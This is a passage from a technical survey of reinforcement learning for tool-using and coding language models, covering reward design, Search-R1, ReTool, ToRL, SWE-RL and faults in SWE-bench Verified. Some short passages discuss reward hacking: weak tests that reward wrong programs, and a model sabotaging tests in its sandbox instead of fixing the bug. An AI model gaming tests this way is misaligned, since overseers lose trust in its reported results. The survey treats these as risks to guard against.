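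*MATCH* gives credit for each level only if the one before is correct. The right tool name earns 0.4, the exact set of parameter names another 0.3, and fully correct values the last 0.3. A call with the wrong unit therefore scores 0.7, one with the unit missing scores 0.4, and one with the wrong tool scores nothing, apart from a small term for layout. Training with this reward on all the data, without the scheduler, reached 59.62% on BFCL, about two points more than with ToolRL's reward. Adding the scheduler raised the score to 62.87%. The exact weights made little difference, with seven allocations scoring between 69.3% and 72.5% on API-Bank.

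Gating also leaves extra calls unpenalized. Under *MATCH*, a model that requested the Paris weather twice, once in each unit, would get full marks. ToolRL's formulas don't penalize an extra call to the same tool either, because they compare sets of names. Requiring the whole output to match exactly, as Tool-N1 does, would deny full marks in both cases.

Other work keeps the graded components but changes how GRPO combines them. When the algorithm normalizes only the total reward, a reply with good layout and mediocre arguments can get the same advantage as one with bad layout and good arguments. *GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward separately within the group before combining them. It repeats the ToolRL set-up with five runs each on the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models, and both accuracy and layout were better than with plain GRPO. *CorrGRPO* (2026), which adjusts for correlations between the components,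 raised the share of fully correct calls on ToolRL's data from 63.38% to 67.61% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 61.97% to 63.38% for Qwen3-8B. These percentages are all multiples of 1/71, so if the test set has only 71 examples, the gains are three calls for Qwen2.5-7B and one for Qwen3-8B.

Tasks that take several turns raise the question of which turn should get the credit. *RC-GRPO* (2026) rewards a whole attempt by multiplying two scores, one for the state that the calls leave behind and one for how many of the essential reference calls the model made, so a zero on either makes the reward zero. *WEFT* (2026) compares rollouts turn by turn, with a binary reward for each turn, and this beat a single score for the whole attempt on every benchmark at both model sizes. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026) separates the credit for the tool calls from the credit for the closing summary. In one run per method, it raised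 the share of tasks solved from about 29% to 59% in 100 steps, compared with 42% for ordinary GRPO. The reward in that experiment was not purely rule-based, because a judge decided which tasks counted as solved.

Multi-turn scores on BFCL need careful interpretation. Two of the benchmark's four multi-turn categories remove a value or a tool that the model needs, and the sensible response is to ask the user. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) shows that the official scoring skips the turn where the model should ask. In the paper's experiment, telling an open model, gemma-4-31B-it, to ask before guessing improved its accuracy in choosing between asking and acting by 4.5 points, but lowered its official score in three of the four categories. A model trained to match reference calls could therefore do well on this part of BFCL while guessing at missing information.

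Many realistic tasks have no single reference call to match, because several sequences of tools would satisfy the user. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context*, Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 write a weighted list of criteria for each task in advance, such as the choice of tools and the accuracy of parameters. A smaller model then scored every attempt against the list. This extends GRPO to tasks that a fixed program cannot grade, but using a neural network as the judge brings back the risk of reward hacking that led DeepSeek to use rules.

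## Training reports on reasoning with a search engine or code interpreter

Neither ToolRL nor Tool-N1 ran any tools during training. If the tool does run, the training data need only a question and its final answer, and the model can use one result to choose its next call. However, training is slower, and the reward is hard to trace to any one step. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (March 2025) trained models this way with a search engine. Within weeks, two other groups had done the same with a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes.

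### One rollout, step by step

The *Search-R1* prompt tells the model to put its reasoning, search queries and final answer inside separate tags. One question asks in which city and state the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious was born. The trained 7B model handled it as follows:

1. It reasoned that it had to identify the singer and wrote the query "Curious fragrance information".
2. The closing search tag made the software pause the model. The software looked up the query in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and pasted the best-matching text, which named Britney Spears, into the rollout.
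3. The model continued from there, with the new text in its context. It searched for "Britney Spears birthplace" and received a passage that gave McComb, Mississippi.
4. It searched again, for the location of McComb, although it already had the answer.
5. It wrote "McComb, Mississippi" inside the answer tags, which ended the rollout. In training, this answer matches the reference and earns a reward of 1.

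A rollout also ends after four actions. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a sentence telling it to rethink. A comparison model, trained by reinforcement learning without search, guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

With a code interpreter, generation pauses when the model finishes a code block. The software runs the code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the training system, and inserts the output. If the code fails, the software inserts the error message so the model can try to fix the mistake.

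### Masking the inserted text

PPO and GRPO adjust the probability of every token in a rollout. Applied to the whole text above, they would train the model to write the Wikipedia passages whenever the final answer was right, and train it away from them whenever the answer was wrong. The model didn't choose those words, so this would be at best a distraction. Researchers therefore mask the inserted tokens, which stay in the context for the model to read but do not count in the loss. If $I_t$ is 1 for a token the model wrote and 0 for an inserted one, and $\ell_t$ is the usual clipped term for token $t$, each rollout contributes

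$$\frac{\sum_t I_t\,\ell_t}{\sum_t I_t}.$$

Jin and colleagues tested this by training with and without the mask. Masking raised average accuracy from 34.3% to 43.1% for a 7B model and from 26.2% to 30.3% for a 3B model, although the unmasked 3B model scored slightly higher on two of the seven test sets. All the code-interpreter projects below also mask the tool's output.

### Assigning credit over several calls

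The whole rollout receives a single score, so in the fragrance example GRPO would reinforce the needless third search as strongly as the two useful ones. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) describes the exact-match reward, which requires the answer to equal a reference after a program has standardized details such as capitals and punctuation. Under this reward, a rollout with two good searches that ended in "McComb" alone would score 0, and training would discourage those searches.

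Useful searches should appear more often in successful rollouts, so these errors partly average out, but more calls mean more noise. PPO, the default in *Search-R1*, may help a little because its value model also assesses unfinished rollouts. Other methods add finer signals. THOR rewards individual steps whose code runs, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) describes SimpleTIR, which discards rollouts that contain a turn with neither code nor a final answer. The problem remains open, and *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (October 2026) compares ways to construct and assign credit for retrievals.

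### Search-R1's results

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on questions from Natural Questions, which mostly need one fact, and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts. They used no SFT and no format reward. Average exact-match accuracy over seven question-answering sets, five of them not used in training, was:

| Method | 3B (%) | 7B (%) | 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no search | 13.4 | 18.1 | 22.7 |
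| Untrained, one search using the question itself | 27.0 | 30.4 | 28.1 |
| Untrained, prompted to search while reasoning | 25.5 | 20.6 | 31.0 |
| Reinforcement learning without search, from base | 22.9 | 27.6 | 35.7 |
| Search-R1, from base | 30.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |
| Search-R1, from instruct | 32.5 | 38.5 | 43.3 |

The abstract reports improvements of 41% (12.7 points) for the 7B model and 20% (5.5 points) for the 3B model, relative to a single search.

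The measured gain from training depends on which untrained baseline is used. The prompted model is the closest match because it also writes its own queries, though it follows a different prompt. At 7B, it scored 2.5 points above the model with no search, and the trained model scored another 22.5 points higher. The model given results from a single search with the original question scored 12.3 points above the model with no search, and the trained model scored 12.7 points above that.

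Some of this gain probably comes from learning the answer format. Reinforcement learning without search raised the 7B model's score by 9.5 points, even though the model had no new source of facts at test time. Exact-match scoring can also understate what untrained models know. When Jin and colleagues asked the untrained 3B model to reason step by step, its score fell from 13.4% to 1.5%. Reasoning first is unlikely to have cut the model's knowledge that much, so the scoring program probably rejected many correct answers because of their wording.

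The choice of algorithm also mattered. The 7B base model reached 43.1% with PPO but 35.0% with GRPO, where the instruct model overtook it at 39.6%. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed in long runs, so Jin and colleagues evaluated the last stable checkpoint from those runs. Their results therefore don't show whether a base or an instruct model is the better starting point.

All the *Search-R1* models are from the Qwen family. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) reports that a parallel project, R1-Searcher, also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *ReSearch* (2025) used GRPO with no examples of reasoning to imitate.

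### ReTool and ToRL

The two early code-interpreter projects both worked on competition mathematics but started training differently. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took written solutions, replaced hand calculations with code and its output, and kept the versions that reached the right answer. They first gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct two passes of SFT on these solutions, then trained it with PPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

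| Training | Interpreter | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not stated | 26.7 | – |
| SFT on text, then reinforcement learning | no | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| SFT with code | yes | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| SFT with code, then reinforcement learning | yes | 67.0 | 49.3 |

Reinforcement learning added 26 points to the SFT model's score on the 2024 exam and 15 on the 2025 exam, with the interpreter available throughout. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model to use the tool more effectively than the SFT examples alone did. The first gain, from 26.7% to 40.9%, combines the effect of SFT with any effect of the interpreter itself.

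The 27-point lead over text-only training on the 2024 exam may overstate the tool's benefit. DeepSeek's text-only run on the matching base model had reached 47.0%, seven points above ReTool's text-only baseline. *ReTool* also reports 72.5% after training a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but gives no score for it before training. DeepSeek had published 72.6% for that model without tools, so the interpreter and the extra training seem to have added nothing on this exam.

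*ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) applied GRPO directly to the 1.5B and 7B base versions of Qwen2.5-Math, without SFT, using 28,740 competition problems and allowing one run of the interpreter per answer. Each model was tested on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and answered each problem once. The 7B model solved 13 (43.3%), about 14 percentage points above the same training without the tool. Qwen's own instruct model solved 8 (26.7%) with the interpreter.

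The paper reports an average of 62.1% for the 7B model over five benchmarks, but the five scores it lists average 56.1%. This reduces the model's lead over Qwen's instruct model with the interpreter from 14.7 points to 8.7. Adding the interpreter to that instruct model without further training raised its average from 39.8% to 47.4%.

The paper does not report a score for the base model with the interpreter, but its plots show that the share of answers containing code rose from about 40% at the start of training to 80% within 100 steps. Reinforcement learning was at least partly increasing how often the model did something it already did, which fits elicitation better than the discovery of a new skill.

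Allowing a second call raised the 1.5B model's average by about two points but slowed training. A training step took 118 seconds without the tool, 237 with one call and 288 with two. Li and colleagues also tried deducting half a point for code that failed to run, which did not help. They suspect that the penalty encourages code too simple to solve the problem.

### A wider range of tasks

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R1-Code-Interpreter*, separated the stages more clearly. They assembled 144 reasoning and planning tasks, such as logic puzzles and stacking blocks in a required order, and held out 37 for testing. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 instruct models on 6,500 successful attempts by GPT-4o, then applied GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and small adjustments for layout and number of turns. Average accuracy on the held-out tasks was:

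| Stage | 3B (%) | 7B (%) | 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, text only | 18.3 | 32.2 | 44.1 |
| Untrained, with interpreter | 20.1 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| After SFT | 48.0 | 57.0 | 60.1 |
| After SFT and ordinary GRPO | 51.5 | 60.6 | 63.6 |
| After SFT and staged GRPO | 58.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |

Before training, access to the interpreter added between 0.3 and 5.9 points. For the 14B model, it raised accuracy on one collection of symbolic tasks but lowered it on another, Big-Bench-Hard, from 80.4% to 70.4%. SFT contributed the most at every size. Since the SFT examples came from GPT-4o, which scored 70.9% on the test tasks with its own interpreter, much of the total gain comes from distillation.

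Ordinary GRPO added only about 3.5 points, whereas it had added 27 on a single task, the "24 game". Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the mixture of tasks, many of which the model almost always or almost never solved, so their groups of answers provided little signal. They therefore estimated each question's success rate $p$ from 20 trial answers, ranked the questions by $4p(1-p)$, and trained on those with $p$ nearest one half before adding the rest. With this staged training, reinforcement learning added 10 to 12 points.

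It still depended on an initial SFT stage, without which even staged GRPO barely improved the 14B model. ToRL needed no SFT, perhaps because its starting models specialized in mathematics and often wrote code already.

*Tool-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to many tools, including a web browser and a file reader, which the model calls by writing Python. The training used 1,300 questions and no SFT. On GAIA, a set of practical research tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 10.3% to 19.4% and the 14B version from 15.2% to 26.7%, with the same tools available before and after training.

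Selecting those questions by difficulty was essential. Ordinary GRPO without the selection lowered the 7B model's score to 9.1%, while keeping only questions that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time raised it to 16.4%. Unlike ToRL's penalty, rewards for code that parses and runs added another 2.4 points. The percentages are consistent with a test of 165 questions, which would make that gain only four questions. The main reward in *Tool-R1* comes from a small language model that judges the answer, so the result is not purely rule-based.

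### Which early findings held

The cleanest separation of tool and training comes from Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, published in August. Their task was Countdown, in which the model combines three or four given numbers to reach a target, and the tool was a calculator. They used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. Accuracy on 1,024 new problems was:

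| Training | No calculator (%) | Calculator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.4 | 35.8 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 50.6 | 56.6 |

Reinforcement learning added 24 points without the calculator and 21 with it. The calculator added 9 points before reinforcement learning and 6 after. The paper also puts the calculator's benefit after reinforcement learning at roughly 10 points, but that figure compares a model trained for 200 steps with the tool to one trained for 100 steps without it. The two gains are largely separate, with no sign of the large joint effect in ReTool's results. But a calculator can do much less than a code interpreter, and the paper does not name its starting model.

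The calculator model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 tries hardly changed, from 73.7% after SFT to 74.0% after RLOO. Reinforcement learning mostly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. The PASS@(k,T) study uses repeated sampling to test whether this is also true of search agents. Other researchers have removed the tool after training to see what the model retains.

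The finding that tools help little without training has held outside the Qwen family. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSciVer*, gave five models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families tools for reading tables and figures in scientific papers, then asked the models whether a claim was supported. On one of two benchmarks, the tools made four of the five untrained models less accurate. After GRPO training with the tools, all five scored higher on both benchmarks than they had without training or tools. None of the main baselines was trained on the same claims without tools, so practice at the task may explain part of the gain.

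Search training also works on much smaller models than Jin and colleagues used, although earlier work had found reinforcement learning alone too unstable below a billion parameters. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B with GRPO and no SFT of their own. In the best run, its average exact-match score rose from 9.2% to 35.2%, with the same search tool and prompt before and after. They chose the best checkpoint using the test questions, which somewhat inflates the result.

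The baseline again depended heavily on the prompt. Before training the model, Jayadas and colleagues raised its score about elevenfold by rewording the instructions. The 3.8-fold gain from training would have looked more than fortyfold if they had measured it from the score with the original wording.

Later work gives less support to Search-R1's exact-match reward. Jayadas and colleagues compared it with two versions of F1, a word-overlap score, using three random seeds for each. At equal training length, exact match came last with every seed, even when they measured the results by exact match. As with tool calls, partial credit gives a weak model more to learn from. If the correct answer is "McComb, Mississippi", then "McComb" alone scores 0.67 under F1 instead of 0. But F1 also rewards some wrong answers, and "Jackson, Mississippi" would get 0.5. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*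 (2026) reports that exact match did better than F1 for models of 3B parameters and above, because models trained on plain F1 stopped giving final answers.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, got better results by having a language model judge the answers than by scoring them with F1. They also found format rewards unnecessary, which supports Jin and colleagues' decision to leave them out.

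GRPO was unstable again in Xu and Wang's experiments, where a run with the calculator broke down after about 30 steps. A DAPO run, which discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, reached 66.0%. The runs also differed in learning rate and other settings, so the filtering may not explain the whole difference. But the staged questions in *R1-Code-Interpreter* and the difficulty filter in *Tool-R1* target the same uninformative groups, and both produced large improvements.

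## Training reports on writing and repairing code

When a model's answer is a program, the training software must run the program to compute the reward. This differs from training with a code interpreter, where the model runs programs on the way to an answer and only the answer earns a reward. DeepSeek ran programs to compute rewards for contest problems from the start of R1-Zero's training. Researchers took longer to apply the same approach to ordinary software work, where a model has to change a large existing program without breaking it.

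### How tests become a reward

A contest problem states what a program must read, what it must print and how long it may take. The training software runs the model's program on a set of inputs, compares each output with the expected one, and stops the program if it exceeds the time limit. The prompt shows a few example inputs, but most of the tests are hidden, so the model cannot earn the reward by writing a program that prints the expected answers without computing them.

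The time limit matters because many slow programs are otherwise correct. Suppose a program must check whether any number appears twice in a list of 100,000 numbers. Comparing every pair takes about 5 billion comparisons, while a program that stores each number it reads needs only 100,000 steps. Both finish almost instantly on short lists, so the time limit separates them only if the tests include a long one.

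Contest sites often keep their tests private. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek made its own for 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, a similar site. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote short programs to generate inputs, including very large inputs and awkward cases such as a string of one repeated letter. DeepSeek then ran submissions known to be correct and discarded any test on which they failed. From the remaining tests, it selected those on which submissions known to be wrong failed. The paper describes this process for R1's cold-start examples. In reinforcement learning, the reward for contest problems also came from hidden tests of correctness and speed.

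The last step of that filtering guards against weak tests, which reward wrong programs. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and the tests are [3], [2, 5] and [1, 4, 9]. A program that returns the last number passes all three. Suppose also that the model samples eight programs, of which two are correct, two return the last number and four crash. GRPO gives the first four an advantage of +1, so it reinforces the wrong method as strongly as the right one. Adding the test [7, 2] changes the advantages to +1.73 for the two correct programs and −0.58 for the other six. Tests can also be too strict and reject correct programs, and later experiments measure how much such reward errors matter.

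Developers must also decide whether to give partial credit to a program that passes only some of the tests. This is risky for contest problems. If the answer is always yes or no, a program that always prints "no" might pass half the tests. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, gave credit only for passing every test, to avoid reward hacking. Even with this simple rule, checking the 2,048 programs produced in each training step at NVIDIA took about seven minutes on 384 processor cores.

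All-or-nothing rewards waste many rollouts on hard problems. With a group of eight rollouts and a 10% chance of success on each, 43% of groups are all wrong or all right and so provide no signal. At a 5% chance of success the figure is 66%. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, use this calculation to argue for partial credit in software engineering, where a task may have a dozen separate requirements. Their reward is

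$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{every existing-behavior test passes}] \times \frac{\text{sum of scores on the new checks}}{\text{number of new checks}}.$$

A rollout that meets 3 of 12 new requirements and breaks nothing scores 0.25, while one that meets all 12 but breaks one existing feature scores 0. Otherwise, a model could earn credit for adding new features while breaking old ones.

### DeepSeek's results by stage

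*DeepSeek-R1* reports scores for the finished models and for three intermediate versions of R1. The four training stages produced, in order, Dev1, Dev2, Dev3 and R1: SFT on the cold-start examples, reinforcement learning, SFT on 800,000 examples, and more reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | V3 | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (%) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
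| Codeforces (rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (%) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

The first two rows measure contest programming. LiveCodeBench collects recent contest problems, here from August 2024 to January 2025, and the Codeforces rating is based on problems from ten contests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues that users reported in real Python projects, and the model must change the project's code so that its tests pass. Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several languages, and DeepSeek required the model to write its edits in a set format.

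R1-Zero beat V3 by 14 points on LiveCodeBench and by 310 rating points on Codeforces. It scored only 1.2 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, or six issues out of 500, and 37 points lower on Aider. These results show that training on rule-based rewards alone produced a model that was good at contest programming but poor at editing code through a tool. The differences don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1-Zero was trained from V3-Base, while V3 is the instruct model.

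R1-Zero's Aider result probably has more to do with following instructions than with writing programs, since the model solves half the problems on LiveCodeBench. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of obeying explicit instructions about format, while V3 scored 86.1%. Weak instruction-following cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the cold-start examples raised the IF-Eval score to 71.7%, yet the Aider score fell further, to 6.7%.

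The Aider score recovered in three steps. The first round of reinforcement learning added 19 points, Dev3 scored another 19 points above Dev2, and the last round added 8.5. DeepSeek credits the middle gain to the new SFT data, which included program repair, web development and other general tasks. Dev3 was trained from the base model again, so its score of 44.8% came entirely from SFT. However, many of the SFT examples were correct answers sampled from the model after the first round of reinforcement learning, so Dev3 also inherited some of the gains from that round. After all four stages, R1 scored less than four points above V3 on Aider.

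In repository repair, by contrast, the two rounds of reinforcement learning added 5.0 and 3.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, while changing the SFT data added one point. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have helped more here than the comparison of V3 with R1-Zero suggests, at least when it started from a model with some SFT.

The last round also added 283 points to the Codeforces rating, the largest gain between any two versions of R1, but only 1.3 points on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek describes the round's effect on code as marginal and says it mostly improved instruction-following and user preference. The round used preference rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, so the first 1,300 were further training on reasoning questions.

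### DeepCoder and other contest programmers

In April 2025, Agentica, an open-source project for reinforcement learning, and the company Together AI released *DeepCoder-14B-Preview*, a smaller model for competitive programming. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one of the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and trained it on about 24,000 problems with tests. Some were LiveCodeBench problems from before August 2024. The problems used to test the model also come from LiveCodeBench, but date from August 2024 onwards.

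*Open, Compact Code Generator* reports that the developers removed problems with fewer than five tests and problems whose reference solutions failed. To earn a reward, a program had to pass a problem's 15 hardest tests, chosen by input length, within 6 to 12 seconds. The training algorithm was GRPO with several changes, most of them from DAPO. Agentica dropped the KL penalty, raised the upper clipping limit, and filtered problems by difficulty before training. It also excluded answers that ran past the length limit from the loss, so that the model was not penalized for long reasoning that was cut off.

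The headline result is a rise from 53.0% to 60.6% on LiveCodeBench. Its size depends on how much text each model may write:

| Limit on answer length (tokens) | Starting model (%) | DeepCoder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 50.2 | 45.6 |
| 32,000 | 53.0 | 57.9 |
| 64,000 | 53.0 | 60.6 |

At the lowest token limit, DeepCoder does worse than the starting model because its answers are longer and more of them are cut off. Raising the limit beyond 32,000 tokens adds almost three points to DeepCoder's score but nothing to the starting model's. Training therefore seems to have taught the model to make good use of longer reasoning, which takes more computing for each answer. The Codeforces rating rose from 1791 to 1936. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises on which the starting model already scored 92.0%, the gain was 0.6 points.

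DeepCoder's final score is close to the 62.8% that Agentica lists for the full R1. Most of that performance came from the starting model, which scored 53.0% before Agentica trained it. Later experiments compare the effects of distillation and reinforcement learning more directly.

A second project found a similar gain with a different starting model. In *NousCoder-14B*, Nous Research trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning on 24,000 contest problems, raising its score on a later version of LiveCodeBench from 60.8% to 67.9%. The run took four days on 48 GPUs. A gain of about seven points therefore seems realistic for a 14B model that already reasons at length.

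Scores have since risen much higher. The NVIDIA model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, reached 87.2% on LiveCodeBench and a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. An earlier NVIDIA model built on the same base scored 68.3% on LiveCodeBench. The 19-point difference is weak evidence of what rewards from tests contribute, because it also reflects new SFT data, several rounds of reinforcement learning and distillation between versions of the model. For the code stage, the team kept only 3,500 problems after removing those that another model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved in all eight attempts.

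### SWE-RL: comparing patches without running them

Unlike contest programs, which are short and run on their own, a real project needs the right versions of other software before its tests will run, and setting this up for thousands of projects is laborious. *SWE-RL*, from researchers at Meta (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, February 2025), avoided the problem by comparing the model's change with the one the project's developers had accepted, without running any of the code during training.

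The team took its data from GitHub pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. It copied 4.6 million repositories, filtered the pull requests down to about 11 million, and selected bug fixes linked to a written issue. It left out all repositories that appear in SWE-bench. Each prompt contained the issue and the full text of the relevant files. The team included some files that did not need to change, because a model trained only on files that needed changes learned to edit every file it saw.

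A reply in the wrong format earned −1. Any other reply earned a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the text of its patch (its set of changes) matched the developers' patch. A standard Python function computed the score by finding matching stretches of characters. This reward is rule-based, but it measures similarity of text, not whether the code behaves correctly. For example, if x is a whole number and the correct line is `if x >= 0:`, the equivalent line `if x > -1:` scores 0.8 when compared on its own, while the incorrect line `if x <= 0:` scores 0.9.

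Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage valid alternative fixes, but it did provide a signal for training. When they gave credit only for an exact match with the developers' patch, the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training, because two people rarely write the same patch.

The team trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for 1,600 steps, with 16 rollouts for each of 32 issues per step, and used no tests in training. The trained model resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, then the best result for a model under 100 billion parameters. For that score, it wrote 500 patches per issue, and the evaluation software chose one by running tests that the model had also written. With 20 patches per issue, the score was 33.6%.

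To measure the effect of training, the researchers told each model which files to change and let it write a single patch:

| Model | Correct format (%) | Issues fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 12.2 | 5.4 |
| Same model, majority vote over 20 patches | 44.6 | 16.6 |
| After SFT | 96.2 | 29.6 |
| After SWE-RL | 95.6 | 34.8 |

Most of the rise from 5.4% to 34.8% of issues fixed seems to come from the model learning to write patches in a usable format. The starting model wrote a usable patch for only about 61 of the 500 issues and fixed 27 of those, or 44%. The trained model wrote a usable patch for 478 issues and fixed 174, or 36%. The lower rate doesn't show that training made the model worse at repair, because the starting model may have managed the format mainly on easier issues.

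The comparison with SFT is more informative because both models had learned the format. The RL model leads the SFT model by 5.2 points, or 26 issues. The SFT data came from the same pull requests, with reasoning written by Llama itself, so neither model had a stronger teacher that could explain the gap.

Wei and colleagues also report that training on software issues raised the model's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 63.2% to 73.7%. This strict scoring accepted only one way of marking the final answer. When the researchers accepted a second way, the starting model's score rose to 70.9% and the trained model's stayed at 73.7%, which reduces the gain from 10.5 points to 2.8. SFT had lowered the strict score to 54.0%, but this apparent damage also disappeared when the second way was accepted. Gains were larger on CRUXEval, which asks what a short program will output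 or which input would produce a given output. Scores rose by 11 to 14 points, though SFT did nearly as well on the output questions.

### Training on repositories by running their tests

Later projects did run the tests. The model works in a sandbox that contains a copy of the codebase, where it can search files, edit code and run commands over many turns. When it finishes, the software runs tests that failed before the change, to check that the model fixed the issue, and tests that passed before, to check that it broke nothing else. Both should now pass.

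The sandbox must also keep the model from earning reward by cheating. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run on about 280 SWE-bench issues in which the model had no internet access, so it could not look up the accepted fixes. The developers also had to filter its commands, because a model that can run any command may find it easier to sabotage the tests than to fix the bug.

DeepSWE, an open model from 2025, was trained with success on verified tasks as the only reward, according to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). In reports that give scores before and after training, gains have mostly been between 5 and 10 points. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning after SFT raised a 4B Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 27.6% to 33.4%. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), a 30B Qwen model rose from about 32% to 42.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which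 covers other programming languages. The reward was whether the tests passed, and before training the developers removed issues that were too easy or too hard for the model. The 42.0% is the highest point on the training curve, so it probably overstates the lasting gain a little.

Yang and colleagues trained their NVIDIA model on software repair in two ways. Many issues used in the first had no working test environment, so GPT-OSS-120B judged the patches instead. This raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 41.9% to 44.3% under a fixed pipeline like the one in *SWE-RL*, and from 49.8% to 50.8% under OpenHands, where the model chooses its own actions.

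In the second method, the team ran the tests inside OpenHands, with 64 rollouts per issue and up to 200 turns each. They dropped all the issues that an intermediate model always solved and 90% of those it never solved. The finished model scored 50.2% under OpenHands, slightly below the 50.8% recorded after training with the judge. Unless the two evaluations differed, the published scores show no benefit from the test-based stage on this benchmark.

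A pass-or-fail result also gives little information about an attempt that may take hundreds of steps. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to judge software changes without running them. They used its scores in reinforcement learning, so the training was not purely rule-based, and the result on SWE-bench Verified was three points higher than with rewards from tests alone.

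### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Most of these results depend on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI created in 2024 to repair an earlier benchmark. Experts reviewed 1,699 problems and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

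OpenAI studied the tests for the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. For example, one problem's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name not mentioned in the issue, so a working fix with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things not included in the issue. One problem describes a single mathematical bug, but its tests cover three because the developers had fixed all three at once.

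OpenAI found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model with no inside knowledge would therefore have trouble scoring much above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit may contain more faults.

Contamination lets models solve some of these problems from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the correct detail that Django had added it in version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce parts of the problem text or the accepted fix for some tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

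Faulty tests weaken some older claims more than others. They barely affect comparisons of one model before and after training. A problem that neither version can pass lowers both scores equally, which makes the gain look slightly smaller than it was. Most scores in the training reports are also far below the level at which faulty tests become the main obstacle to a higher score.

Contamination is harder to dismiss, even though both versions have the same pretraining. Reinforcement learning might make a model more likely to produce a fix it has already seen, which would look like better engineering on the benchmark. Wei and colleagues kept SWE-bench repositories out of their reinforcement learning data but could not remove them from Llama's pretraining. DeepSeek removed pretraining text that shared sequences of ten words with test questions or solutions, but acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that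 paraphrases could have remained. OpenAI's experiment covered only newer models, so it does not show how much contamination affected the 2025 results.

Rankings of models built on different base models are the least reliable, because their training data may have included different shares of the answers. For example, SWE-RL's 5.2-point lead over supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of the same base model is much more informative than the claim that its model was comparable to GPT-4o.

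The same faults can distort training. Many training sets take their tests from real pull requests, as SWE-bench did. If a test requires a function name that isn't in the issue, a correct fix that uses a different name earns a reward of 0, and training pushes the model towards guessing what the original developers wrote.

### Gains on newer benchmarks

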